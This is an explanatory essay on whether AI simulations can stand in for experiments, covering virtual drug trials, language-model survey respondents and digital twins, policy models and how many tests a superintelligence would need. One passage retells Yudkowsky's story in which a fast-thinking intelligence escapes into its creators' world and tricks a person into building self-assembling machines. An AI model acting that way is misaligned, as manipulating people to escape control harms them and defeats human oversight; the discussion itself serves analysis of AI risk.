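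By October 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, with a decision due in early 2027. Its status as an AI drug is disputed because its inventors combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and researchers had found its target by studying human genetics. People born with a version of a gene that is more active or less active than usual provide a natural experiment on what a drug targeting that gene's protein might do. Such data could help AI with the biology that Phase II trials test.

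### Virtual patients

A virtual trial simulates the patients as well as the drug. One equation might describe how fast a patient's body removes the drug, and another how a given concentration affects the disease. The program gives each virtual patient a different age, weight or set of genes, then simulates each one both with and without the drug. A real trial can't observe the same patient both ways at the same time, so it needs many patients to average out chance differences between its two groups. But if the equations rest on a mistaken assumption about the disease, simulating more patients won't correct it.

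The Danish start-up BioinvestGPT uses DNA data to simulate people who meet a trial's entry criteria (Beasley, 2026, *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, Reuters). In July, the company sent Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results came out. By October, it had been right about five of six. For example, it correctly predicted that Novartis' muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran would fail, a result that wiped $30 billion off Novartis' market value.

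The simulation was wrong about pelacarsen, a drug that lowers the blood level of a cholesterol carrier called lipoprotein(a). It predicted success, but the drug did not reduce heart attacks and strokes. The company's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue told Reuters that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the model had left out inherited differences in the size of the particle.

Making these predictions in advance was a fair test, but there were only six. Tossing a coin for each trial would give at least five correct predictions 11 per cent of the time. Predicting failure every time would have given four, if AstraZeneca and Ionis' heart drug, which showed a weak benefit, counts as a failure. A method that is right 80 per cent of the time is about four times as likely as a coin to get exactly five right, so the record is mild evidence that the method works.

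BioinvestGPT has also predicted that Biogen's drug litifilimab will fail in two lupus trials and that zasocitinib will fail in trials for two bowel diseases. The bowel trials are in Phase II, where 72 per cent of drugs fail, so two more failures would add little evidence that the program can predict results. Diana Gallagher of Biogen made a related criticism to Reuters, that only two biologic drugs have ever won approval for lupus, so a program that learns from past trials may tend to predict failure whatever the drug.

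Even a moderately accurate program could prevent many failed trials. Suppose 100 drugs are about to enter Phase III, 55 of which would succeed, and a program correctly predicts 80 per cent of the successes and 80 per cent of the failures. A company that relied on these predictions would cancel 36 of the 45 trials that would have failed, along with 11 that would have succeeded. The success rate of the remaining trials would be 83 per cent, but patients would lose 11 useful drugs, and nobody would find out which of the 47 cancelled drugs they were.

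*When AI predicts what works, but not why* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, expects researchers to be able to test drugs on 1,000 virtual patients within a decade. He sees the shortage of clinical data as the biggest obstacle and does not expect simulations to replace human trials. The structural biologist Daniela Rhodes called simulating how different people react to a drug "science fiction still", because many trials have studied mainly men in a limited age range.

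### Does a better drug need a shorter trial?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that trials could take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the time needed to run its trial.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and they predict unusually well which drugs will work. As a result, 83.7 per cent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8 per cent across diseases. Yet because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break bones, these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in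 late-stage development.

Teslo is right that a high chance of success doesn't shorten the wait, but a large effect can. If h is the fracture rate with the drug divided by the rate without it, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

$$\frac{42}{(\ln h)^2}$$

fractures to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Suppose 1 per cent of untreated patients have a fracture each year. If the drug prevents 30 per cent of these, the trial needs about 330 fractures, which takes 13,000 people three years. If the drug prevents half of them, 87 fractures are enough, and the same 13,000 people will have them in 11 months.

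So Amodei's year is possible for a drug that is much more effective than today's. The main trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine, for example, began in July 2020 and enrolled more than 40,000 people. By November, there had been 162 cases among those given a placebo and 8 among those given the vaccine. The trial produced a result quickly because the infection was common and the vaccine's effect was very large.

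New osteoporosis drugs are harder to test because they may have to beat an existing treatment. If that treatment halves the fracture rate and the new drug prevents 30 per cent of the remaining fractures, the trial would need 13,000 people for about six years. A short trial also cannot show whether the benefit lasts or whether harm appears later. Teslo expects that proving an ageing drug's effect on lifespan would take decades.

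Teslo also distinguishes large Phase III trials, which mainly confirm that a drug works, from small early trials, in which researchers learn how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. If AI ever predicts Phase III results reliably enough to make those trials a formality, it will probably be because it has learned from many early trials. Regulators could therefore speed up AI drug design by making early trials easier to run.

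### Legal and biological delays

Some of the waiting is due purely to legal requirements. In the United States, a company must get an ethics board's approval and submit an application to the FDA before it starts Phase I. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, which can still stop an unsafe study. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast.

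Other delays come from how companies and hospitals work. The average time to complete all of a drug's clinical trials rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), by an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. Companies also lose a lot of time between trials deciding what to do next. AI could help with much of this, for example by matching patients to trials and drafting applications.

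Changing the law cannot make fractures happen sooner in an osteoporosis trial, but regulators can accept an earlier measurement, such as bone density, in place of the final outcome. Teslo recounts that it took 12 years to get bone density qualified for this purpose, mainly because different companies held the data, few people would pay for work that would benefit everyone, and the approval process was slow and opaque. Such measurements can also mislead. The drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) as intended but failed to prevent heart attacks and strokes, which a trial measuring only lipoprotein(a) would not have shown.

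The FDA is also working out when to accept computed evidence. In January 2025 it proposed rules for AI models that support decisions about a drug's safety or effectiveness. A company would have to state what question the model is used to answer, how much the decision depends on the model and what would happen if the model were wrong, then provide evidence to match the risk. Around the start of October 2026, US regulators announced measures to speed up trials. A federal health official told Reuters that these could help create a path for predictive AI.

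So far the FDA has been most willing to drop human tests for biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological medicines. In October 2025 it proposed that many of them would no longer need a separate trial to test how well they work. Laboratories can compare the copy with the original in great detail, and the original has already gone through trials.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi argue that the FDA should apply the same reasoning elsewhere. They say it should ask what each trial is meant to find out, and accept a model if it can provide that information and has correctly predicted results in real patients before. A model of a new Alzheimer's drug would not meet this standard if the drug acted on a target never tested in people, because there would be no patients' results to check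 the model against.

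## Can a simulated society replace trying a policy or product on people?

The success of a new tax or snack depends on the decisions of many people. Nobody has equations for those decisions as reliable as the ones for airflow or electrons. Researchers therefore simulate a society either by writing simple rules for each simulated person or by prompting a language model to answer as a particular person would.

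### Schelling's neighbourhoods

An agent-based model gives each simulated person or household, called an agent, a few rules for responding to its surroundings. The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known example around 1970, after moving coins on a board. In a typical version, each square is a house with up to eight neighbours. Some houses are empty, and red and blue households occupy the rest at random. A household is content if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. Otherwise it moves to an empty house, and the moves continue until everyone is content.

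With equal numbers of red and blue households, a household with eight neighbours has four of its own colour on average. It needs three to meet its 30 per cent minimum, and about 14 per cent of such households start with fewer. Each move can make another household want to move. Suppose a red household leaves, and one of its red neighbours had three reds among eight neighbours. That neighbour now has two among seven, or 29 per cent, and wants to leave as well. If the first household moves in beside a blue one with two blues among six neighbours, the blue household's share falls from 33 to 29 per cent, so it also wants to leave. By the time the moves stop, about 70 per cent of an average household's neighbours share its colour, although no household required more than 30 per cent.

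The model shows that mild preferences are enough to divide a city, but not that they divided any real one. Racial discrimination by landlords or differences in income can produce the same pattern. A law against such discrimination might therefore change one city a great deal and hardly affect another with an identical pattern. To predict the law's effect in a given city, a modeller first needs data on how people there find their homes.

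### Asking a language model

With a language model, researchers don't have to write rules for how simulated people behave. They describe a person to the model, using anything from a few demographic facts to a long interview, and ask how that person would answer a question. Repeating this for, say, a thousand descriptions produces a simulated survey. To simulate an experiment, researchers run the survey with and without a treatment, such as a message about vaccination, and calculate the difference between the average answers.

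The agents can also interact. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town whose inhabitants remembered events and made plans. One hundred people compared the agents' interview answers for believability, a much easier standard to meet than accuracy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that researchers have since simulated a universal basic income among more than 10,000 agents. The paper also presents its own simulation of how Canadians with different skills judge their government's AI strategy.

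For a stricter test, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. In an updated version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers without seeing their replies to the questions it was predicting:

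| Basis of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The study's first version reported a score of 85 per cent, which others still quote. This score is the simulation's accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. The best simulation in the table scores 92 per cent on this measure, but predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75. A more informative result is that the best simulation closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

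The interviews did not help predict how people played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. In these games, the simulations were about as accurate as predicting that everyone would make the average choice.

### Predicting experiments

A company or government usually wants to know what difference a change would make. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 survey experiments that had been run on representative samples of Americans. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so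 the model was not just reproducing results from its training data.

However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology points out. If a message raises support for a policy by 3 points, the model might predict 6. A campaign can still use such predictions to choose between messages. Halving the predictions would help only if simulations always exaggerated by the same factor, but in the five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, even the best-informed simulations exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9.

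The correlations were also lower in 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once. This is probably because those interventions often aim at the same outcome and differ less in their effects. Experts forecast these results about as well as the model did, and Bickley notes that combined human and model forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the results of 276 of them. Accuracy was lower for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The model's training data may have included reports of some of these experiments.

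### Averages and individuals

A simulation can predict a group's average response correctly without predicting how individuals differ, as happens if it gives everyone the average answer. It can also rank individuals perfectly but get the average wrong, for example by scoring everyone one point too high.

Digital twins, simulations of particular real people, have done poorly on both tasks. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was 0.20. The twins' answers were 74.8 per cent accurate, measured by how close they were to the person's on the answer scale. Simulations that used only demographic facts were 74.6 per cent accurate, and random answers 62.9 per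 cent. The twins' average answer was typically wrong by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten real people would estimate the average roughly as accurately.

Peng and colleagues also found that twins resembled a generic simulation, given no personal information, more than they resembled the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the opposite, with 73 per cent of answers matching the person and 64 per cent matching the generic simulation. The questions may explain the difference. Park and colleagues' interviews directly answered about one in ten of their survey questions and gave clues to another four in ten, whereas many of Peng and colleagues' questions concerned new situations. Better models may also have helped Park and colleagues, although Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, with modest results at best.

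### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

People tend to keep whatever option someone has already selected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the classic result was in their training data.

Simulated opinion polls show a similar pattern. The simulation in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by Morris, Leff and Enns came within about 2 points of real polls on Donald Trump's approval rating and on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it was wrong by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because extra agents cancel out chance variation but not errors they all share. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* by Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026)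 also found that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. A companion report by Smith and colleagues found that simulated surveys exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

*Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested predictions made five weeks before the vote in 14 races. The simulated voters missed the winning margins by 8.3 points and predicted 9 winners correctly, while averages of real polls missed by 6.4 points and predicted 10. Morris and colleagues did both studies at Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, but the company published the unfavourable details for both methods. The gap is modest given that the simulation required no new interviews with voters, though it relied on the 2024 results and Pew's surveys of party loyalty.

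Ben Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, argues that elections are a special case because votes can be counted. A forecaster can use any method that predicts the count, even one that doesn't involve talking to voters. Opinions about a new policy have no such count to check a simulation against.

Some results on new questions are better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared a small specialised model with Claude Opus 5.5. Opus's predicted answers to new questions would have matched the real totals if 3.3 per cent of respondents had switched answers, compared with 4.7 per cent for the specialised model. The specialised model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics.

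### What companies sell

Companies already sell simulated people. Peng and colleagues note that the start-up Simile, which grew out of the interview study, raised $100 million. In *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*, StatSocial claims an average error of 3.3 points for its own twins on subjects such as shopping, sport and health. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, discusses simulated focus groups for political campaigns.

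A test on a consumer product, plant-based meat, was less encouraging. Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey three times with real people and generated 21 simulated datasets using ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. According to *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), the simulations became good at reproducing their own earlier results but not as good at reproducing people's answers. A company that checks a simulation only by running it again could therefore trust it too much. The survey platform Prolific, which recruits human participants, tried to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans by simulation and recommended the method only for exploratory research (Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*).

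An online shop can often try two designs on real customers within days, so simulation saves it little time. Simulating a pension reform would save far more time, because the reform's effects take decades to appear. But there are far fewer results from past pension reforms to validate the simulation against.

### Asking fewer people

Researchers can also use simulated answers to reduce the number of real participants. Suppose they survey 1,000 people, simulate the same 1,000, and also simulate a very large group from the same population. The real answers show how far the simulation is wrong on average, and the researchers subtract that error from the large simulated average. If r is the correlation between real and simulated answers, they get the same precision as an ordinary survey of n people from about

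$$n(1-r^2)$$

participants. With the twins' correlation of 0.20, they would still need 960 people instead of 1,000. With a correlation of 0.7, they would need 510. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that the saving has to cover the cost of building the twins, including the long questionnaires behind them.

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise favours adding model predictions to experiments with people over replacing the participants. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) accept simulation alone for exploring ideas but want human data and statistical corrections to confirm an effect.

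### Predicting lives

Predicting what will happen to a particular person is harder still. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received data on several thousand American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports how the predictions scored on data the teams had not seen. On a scale where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

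Weak methods probably explain little of the prediction error. Salganik and colleagues found that the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so very different programs failed on the same children. A few thousand families may still be too few for any program to learn rare patterns. In 2023, Danish researchers trained a neural network on records of about six million people, and it predicted early deaths better than several older methods.

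Missing data is a more plausible explanation. The teams had thousands of variables but no information about what happened between the ages of nine and 15. If a parent lost a job because a factory closed when the child was 13, a survey taken at age nine could not have recorded it. Someone with the factory's accounts might have predicted the closure, but probably not the car accident that kept another child out of school for months. Some of the apparent randomness therefore comes from missing data, and some would remain with any records that researchers could realistically collect. Lundberg and others later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that researchers should expect such unpredictability even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

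A government can choose a policy without predicting what will happen to each person. Similarly, insurers can estimate how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. The low scores for predicting individual lives matter more when officials want to use a program to decide which families should get help.

### When people adapt to the policy

An average from the past can mislead if a policy changes how people behave. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made this argument against the large statistical models that governments then used to compare policies. His main example was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment, in per cent, follows

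$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where π is inflation and π^e is the inflation people expect. Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, for example because firms mistake rising prices for rising demand and hire more workers.

If inflation has long varied around 2 per cent and everyone expects 2, the data will fit u = 6 − 0.5π very well, where u is the unemployment rate and π is inflation, both in per cent. A government that relies on this formula will expect 6 per cent inflation to cut unemployment to 3 per cent. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and the country is left with the extra inflation. More data from the old period would not have exposed the error, because expectations never changed in that period.

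Lucas proposed modeling what a policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology, and calculating how people would adapt. In the example, an economist who includes expectations gets the right answer. But it is hard to know how people form expectations and how quickly they revise them. The economist Christopher Sims replied that most policy changes are small and resemble earlier ones, so models fitted to the past often remain useful. Economists can also look for places that have already tried a similar policy.

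A language model can also simulate how people would respond to a new policy from a description of it. However, Park and colleagues found that simulated players chose the option that earned them the most money more often than real players did, even when the simulations were based on full interviews with those players. A model with this bias might predict that people will exploit a new tax rule faster and more thoroughly than they would.

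Trials on real people can miss such adaptation too. Giving a thousand people a basic income for two years does not show how wages would change if everyone received it for life. When French researchers tested help for young job seekers, they gave it to a larger share of them in some towns than in others. They found that some of those who got jobs did so at the expense of others who received no help. An ordinary trial comparing people with and without help in one town would have counted those jobs as a benefit. An agent-based model can at least represent the competition for jobs, if its builder has good measurements of how employers hire.

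### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a prediction can also change people's behaviour. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London used an agent-based model to estimate that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public reacted. A week later the government ordered a lockdown, and far fewer people died in that first wave. The lower death toll neither refutes nor confirms the estimate, because the estimate was for a Britain that did not react.

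A forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the social scientist Herbert Simon showed in 1954. Suppose a motorway will have a 60-minute delay if nobody hears a forecast, and each minute of forecast delay persuades enough drivers to stay at home to cut the real delay by half a minute. A forecast of 60 minutes then produces a delay of 30. To find a forecast F that comes true, the forecaster solves

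$$F = 60 - 0.5F$$

and announces 40 minutes.

At least one public forecast will come true even after people react to it if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes smoothly with the forecast. There may be no such forecast if people react all at once. For example, if forecasting a delay of more than 35 minutes cuts the delay to 10 minutes, and any other forecast leaves it at 60, no public forecast can come true. A company can avoid the problem by keeping its sales forecast private, but a health ministry often publishes a forecast so that people will react. To learn how strongly people react, the ministry has to publish some forecasts and measure what happens.

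## How many experiments could a more intelligent system do without?

Where simulation falls short, people run physical experiments. The number they need depends partly on how well they reason, because a better scientist learns more from old results and chooses more informative experiments. Some writers on AI expect that a system much more intelligent than any person would need very few.

### Thought in place of tests

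The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humans stand for a fast AI and the aliens who contact them stand for us. The stars begin to flicker in code, at about one bit a second, and take a month and a half to send a single picture. The next picture comes ten years later. The people of this Earth have an average IQ of 140, and with so long to think, they work out much of the physics of the aliens' world from the first few pictures. They conclude that their universe is a simulation running on a computer there. Eventually they talk their way onto the aliens' internet and trick somebody into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. All this takes three of the aliens' days from the first conversation.

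Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He thinks a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that data limit what anyone can infer, but thinks scientists are nowhere near that limit.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, makes a more practical argument. Its page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* lists ways to avoid or speed up tests. Old measurements may already contain the answer. Many quick, unreliable tests may be as good as one slow, reliable one. A researcher can also run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards, or build a device that works under each of the ten most plausible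 theories instead of testing which one is correct.

People test less when testing is harder. Software engineers constantly run programs that don't quite work, because a trial takes seconds. Engineers who build space probes think much longer before a launch, because they can't easily fix a probe afterwards. The number of experiments in a field therefore depends partly on how easy they are compared with thinking, so a system that can think more easily should run fewer. But the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement acknowledges that even a very fast thinker would sometimes have to wait for results.

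Its example of designing for more than one theory is the satellite navigation system GPS. Relativity predicts that clocks in a GPS orbit gain about 38 microseconds a day, which some people involved in the project doubted. A test satellite launched in 1977 therefore carried a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, measured almost exactly the predicted gain, and switched it on. The design let them launch before settling the question, but they still needed a measurement to choose the setting.

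Other designs need no measurement. A builder can use some extra wood to make a beam thick enough for every plausible rate of creep. This method is less useful in medicine, because a patient can't safely take ten drugs in case one of ten theories about a disease is right.

### What Einstein already had

The supplement's main historical example is general relativity. Astronomers first confirmed one of its new predictions during a solar eclipse in 1919, when they measured how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. By then the theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and the supplement argues that careful thinkers did not need the eclipse measurements. Scientists usually give a theory less credit for explaining known results, because it is easy to adjust a theory until it fits them. A reasoner that avoided making such adjustments could learn more from old data.

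Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, or about a hundredth of a degree. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated the shift from an early version of general relativity and got only 18 arcseconds. The finished theory of 1915 gave 43. So an old measurement had exposed a faulty theory, as a new experiment might have. Einstein still kept the faulty version for two more years, which tends to support Yudkowsky's point about inefficiency. Thought alone also corrected Einstein's 1911 prediction for the bending of starlight, which was about half the true value. The finished theory doubled it before anyone had measured the bending.

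But the old data were extremely good. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier discovered Mercury's extra shift from records of the planet crossing the Sun that went back to 1697. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) lists other measurements Einstein could draw on. Newton had shown to one part in a thousand that different objects fall equally fast, Laplace improved this to one part in ten million, and Eötvös to one in a billion. Because everything falls equally fast, a person in a windowless lift cannot tell whether gravity is pulling things down or the lift is accelerating upwards. Einstein built general relativity on this idea.

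Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proofs, but cannot make the leap to a new explanation. He points to Einstein, who could not have found general relativity by looking for patterns in a mass of data, because Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly in Newton's theory of gravity.

Some researchers have tested this by training models only on old texts, as Zhang Jiaxin describes in a Chinese newspaper article, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?", 2026). Given a description of how light knocks electrons out of metal, one model trained on texts from before 1900 produced the explanation that light breaks up into many separate pulses. That is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model mostly failed to explain what it was given. This is weak evidence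 about the best AI systems, which learn from far more text than survives from before 1900. AI has also introduced new ideas in mathematics. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called AI's refutation in May 2026 of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance.

Mullainathan and colleagues found a clearer failure in physics. They trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it learned a different, wrong law for each planetary system. The data were good enough to reveal one simple law, so a better reasoner would have helped in this case.

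### What a webcam cannot show

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The main objection is that a webcam can't detect the effects that distinguish one theory of gravity from another. According to Newton's theory, two 100-gram apples falling side by side half a metre apart attract each other, but in a one-second fall each would move towards the other by only about a hundredth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom. A webcam pixel that covers half a millimetre spans nearly 40 million times that distance.

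Averaging can reveal effects smaller than a pixel, but here it would take about 10^15 falls. Even then, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls. titotal points out that the apples may also change the flow of air between them in a way that always nudges them together. Averaging would not remove that error, because it isn't random. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, with heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

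Without such an apparatus, many theories fit the video equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship resembles Einstein's lift, so a good enough reasoner might well think of general relativity from the video, as Yudkowsky claims. But if two theories give the images the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged, however intelligent the reasoner is.

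Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that the laws of physics are short. A program that simulates general relativity might take up less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes. But nearly all of that data describes the apple, the light and the background, and later frames mostly repeat earlier ones. titotal's article includes pictures of an apple and some grass, and reveals near the end that both came from computer graphics with neither theory of gravity in the code. A system that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they showed.

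titotal grants that a real AI would have much more to work with than a webcam. It could read the scientific literature, including Cavendish's results. The apple therefore shows that some questions need particular measurements, but not how many of today's open questions do.

### The fewest tests that could work

Information theory gives a minimum number of tests. A test with m distinguishable outcomes provides at most log₂ m bits of information, so a yes-or-no test provides at most one. To be sure of identifying one of N equally likely hypotheses, a researcher needs at least

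$$\frac{\log_2 N}{\log_2 m}$$

tests. For a million hypotheses and yes-or-no tests, this is 19.9, which means 20 tests.

Suppose one of a million bottles contains poison. A chemist who tests them one by one will need about half a million tests on average. But the chemist can number the bottles in binary, with 20 digits each, and test 20 mixtures. The first mixture gets a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second a drop from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. A positive result means the poisoned bottle has a 1 in that place, and a negative result means it has a 0, so the 20 results give its number.

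This design needs 25,000 times fewer tests, but no design could guarantee finding the poisoned bottle with 19. The design relies on knowing that only one bottle is poisoned, and on a test that can detect one drop among half a million. The 20 tests can all run at once, because none depends on the result of another. The minimum number of tests can therefore be larger than the minimum number of serial rounds, which must follow one another because each depends on the result of the last.

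The minimum number of experiments falls when each one yields more information. If each test had a thousand distinguishable outcomes, two tests could be enough to identify the right hypothesis among a million. Biologists use this principle when they give each of thousands of cell variants its own DNA tag, grow them together in one flask and count the tags to see which variants survived.

Good use of old data also lowers the average number of tests. Suppose earlier results make one bottle 90 per cent likely to be the poisoned one. The chemist tests it first and needs the other 20 tests only one time in ten, so the average is three tests. This is the kind of saving Yudkowsky has in mind, but it depends on the earlier results being as informative as they seem. If the suspected bottle is the poisoned one only half the time, the average is 11.

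### Noise

Most real tests provide less than their maximum information because chance affects the results. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between the averages of two groups, researchers need about

$$\frac{16}{d^2}$$

subjects in each. This gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none.

Suppose people's blood pressure varies with a standard deviation of 10 units, and a drug lowers it by 1. Then d is 0.1, and the trial needs 1,600 people in each group. With only 50 in each, the averages would typically differ by about 2 units by chance alone. Better reasoning about the same 100 readings can't separate the drug's effect from that chance variation.

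A cleverer researcher could, however, redesign the trial to need fewer people. Everyone could take the drug for one period and a placebo for another. If blood pressure readings from the same person correlate at 0.8, this removes most of the variation between people from the comparison. A model might also predict each person's blood pressure without the drug. If predicted and actual values correlate at 0.9, the trial would need only 19 per cent of the original sample, by the same arithmetic that lets simulated answers reduce the size of a survey.

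| Design of the trial | People needed |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 3,200 |
| Two groups, plus a model that predicts each person's blood pressure | about 600 |
| Everyone takes the drug and the placebo in turn | 320 |

Researchers can also test several drugs in one trial. If they randomly assign each of three drugs separately, they can use the same 3,200 people for all three comparisons, instead of 9,600 people in three trials. This works well if the drugs don't affect one another much. If they do, the researchers need more people to find out how.

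These methods depend on where the variation comes from. A better instrument removes variation caused by a crude one. To remove variation caused by differences between people, researchers need to know what causes the differences well enough to predict outcomes. Such predictions can be poor. A model as good as the best predictions of school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge would reduce the number of people needed from 3,200 only to about 2,560. It is also impossible to give everyone the drug and the placebo in turn if the outcome is death or a permanent cure. Intelligence can therefore reduce the noise a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

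### How well does AI choose experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts on eight problems from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The tested AI proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI wrote all the code. The 24 experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. Everyone had up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

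A model counts as twice as efficient as an expert if it needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

Extra thinking may have saved some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, the model became 1.38 times as efficient, though the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The range for that estimate was 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

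Models are also getting better at predicting results, which can make an experiment unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The simplest method, guessing that the next score will equal the last one, gives a baseline error. Some error is unavoidable because repeating an experiment gives slightly different scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline and this unavoidable error. If the trend continues, they will close 90 per cent of it by October 2030.

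The models were worse than the experts at handling noise. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied from run to run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a wholly new component, but neither did any of the experts' solutions.

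### Is AI research a good guide to other sciences?

AI research suits this kind of test unusually well. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with clear scores, little noise and feedback that typically took less than ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance, but one would expect efficiency to fall.

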